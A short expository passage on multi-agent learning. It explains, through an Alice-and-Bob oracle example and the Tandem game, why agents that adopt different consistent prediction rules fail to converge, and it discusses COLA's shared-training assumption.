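Predicting decisions and predicting learning steps can both go wrong when there is more than one consistent solution and the agents use different ones. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask an oracle whether the other will probably cooperate, then cooperate if the answer is yes and defect if it is no. The answers are consistent if both are yes or both are no. But if Alice is told yes and Bob is told no, she cooperates, he defects, and both predictions are wrong. The Tandem game at α = 1 also has two consistent rules, −½(s − 2) and −2(s + 1), where s is the sum of the agents' parameters. If each agent uses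 a different rule, every step multiplies the difference between s and −0.4 by −1.5, and the agents never settle.

Agents therefore need to have a solution and to agree on it. COLA's networks agree because they train together, which independently built agents would not do. Wyeth and colleagues consider the assumption of a shared oracle critical but hard to justify in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.
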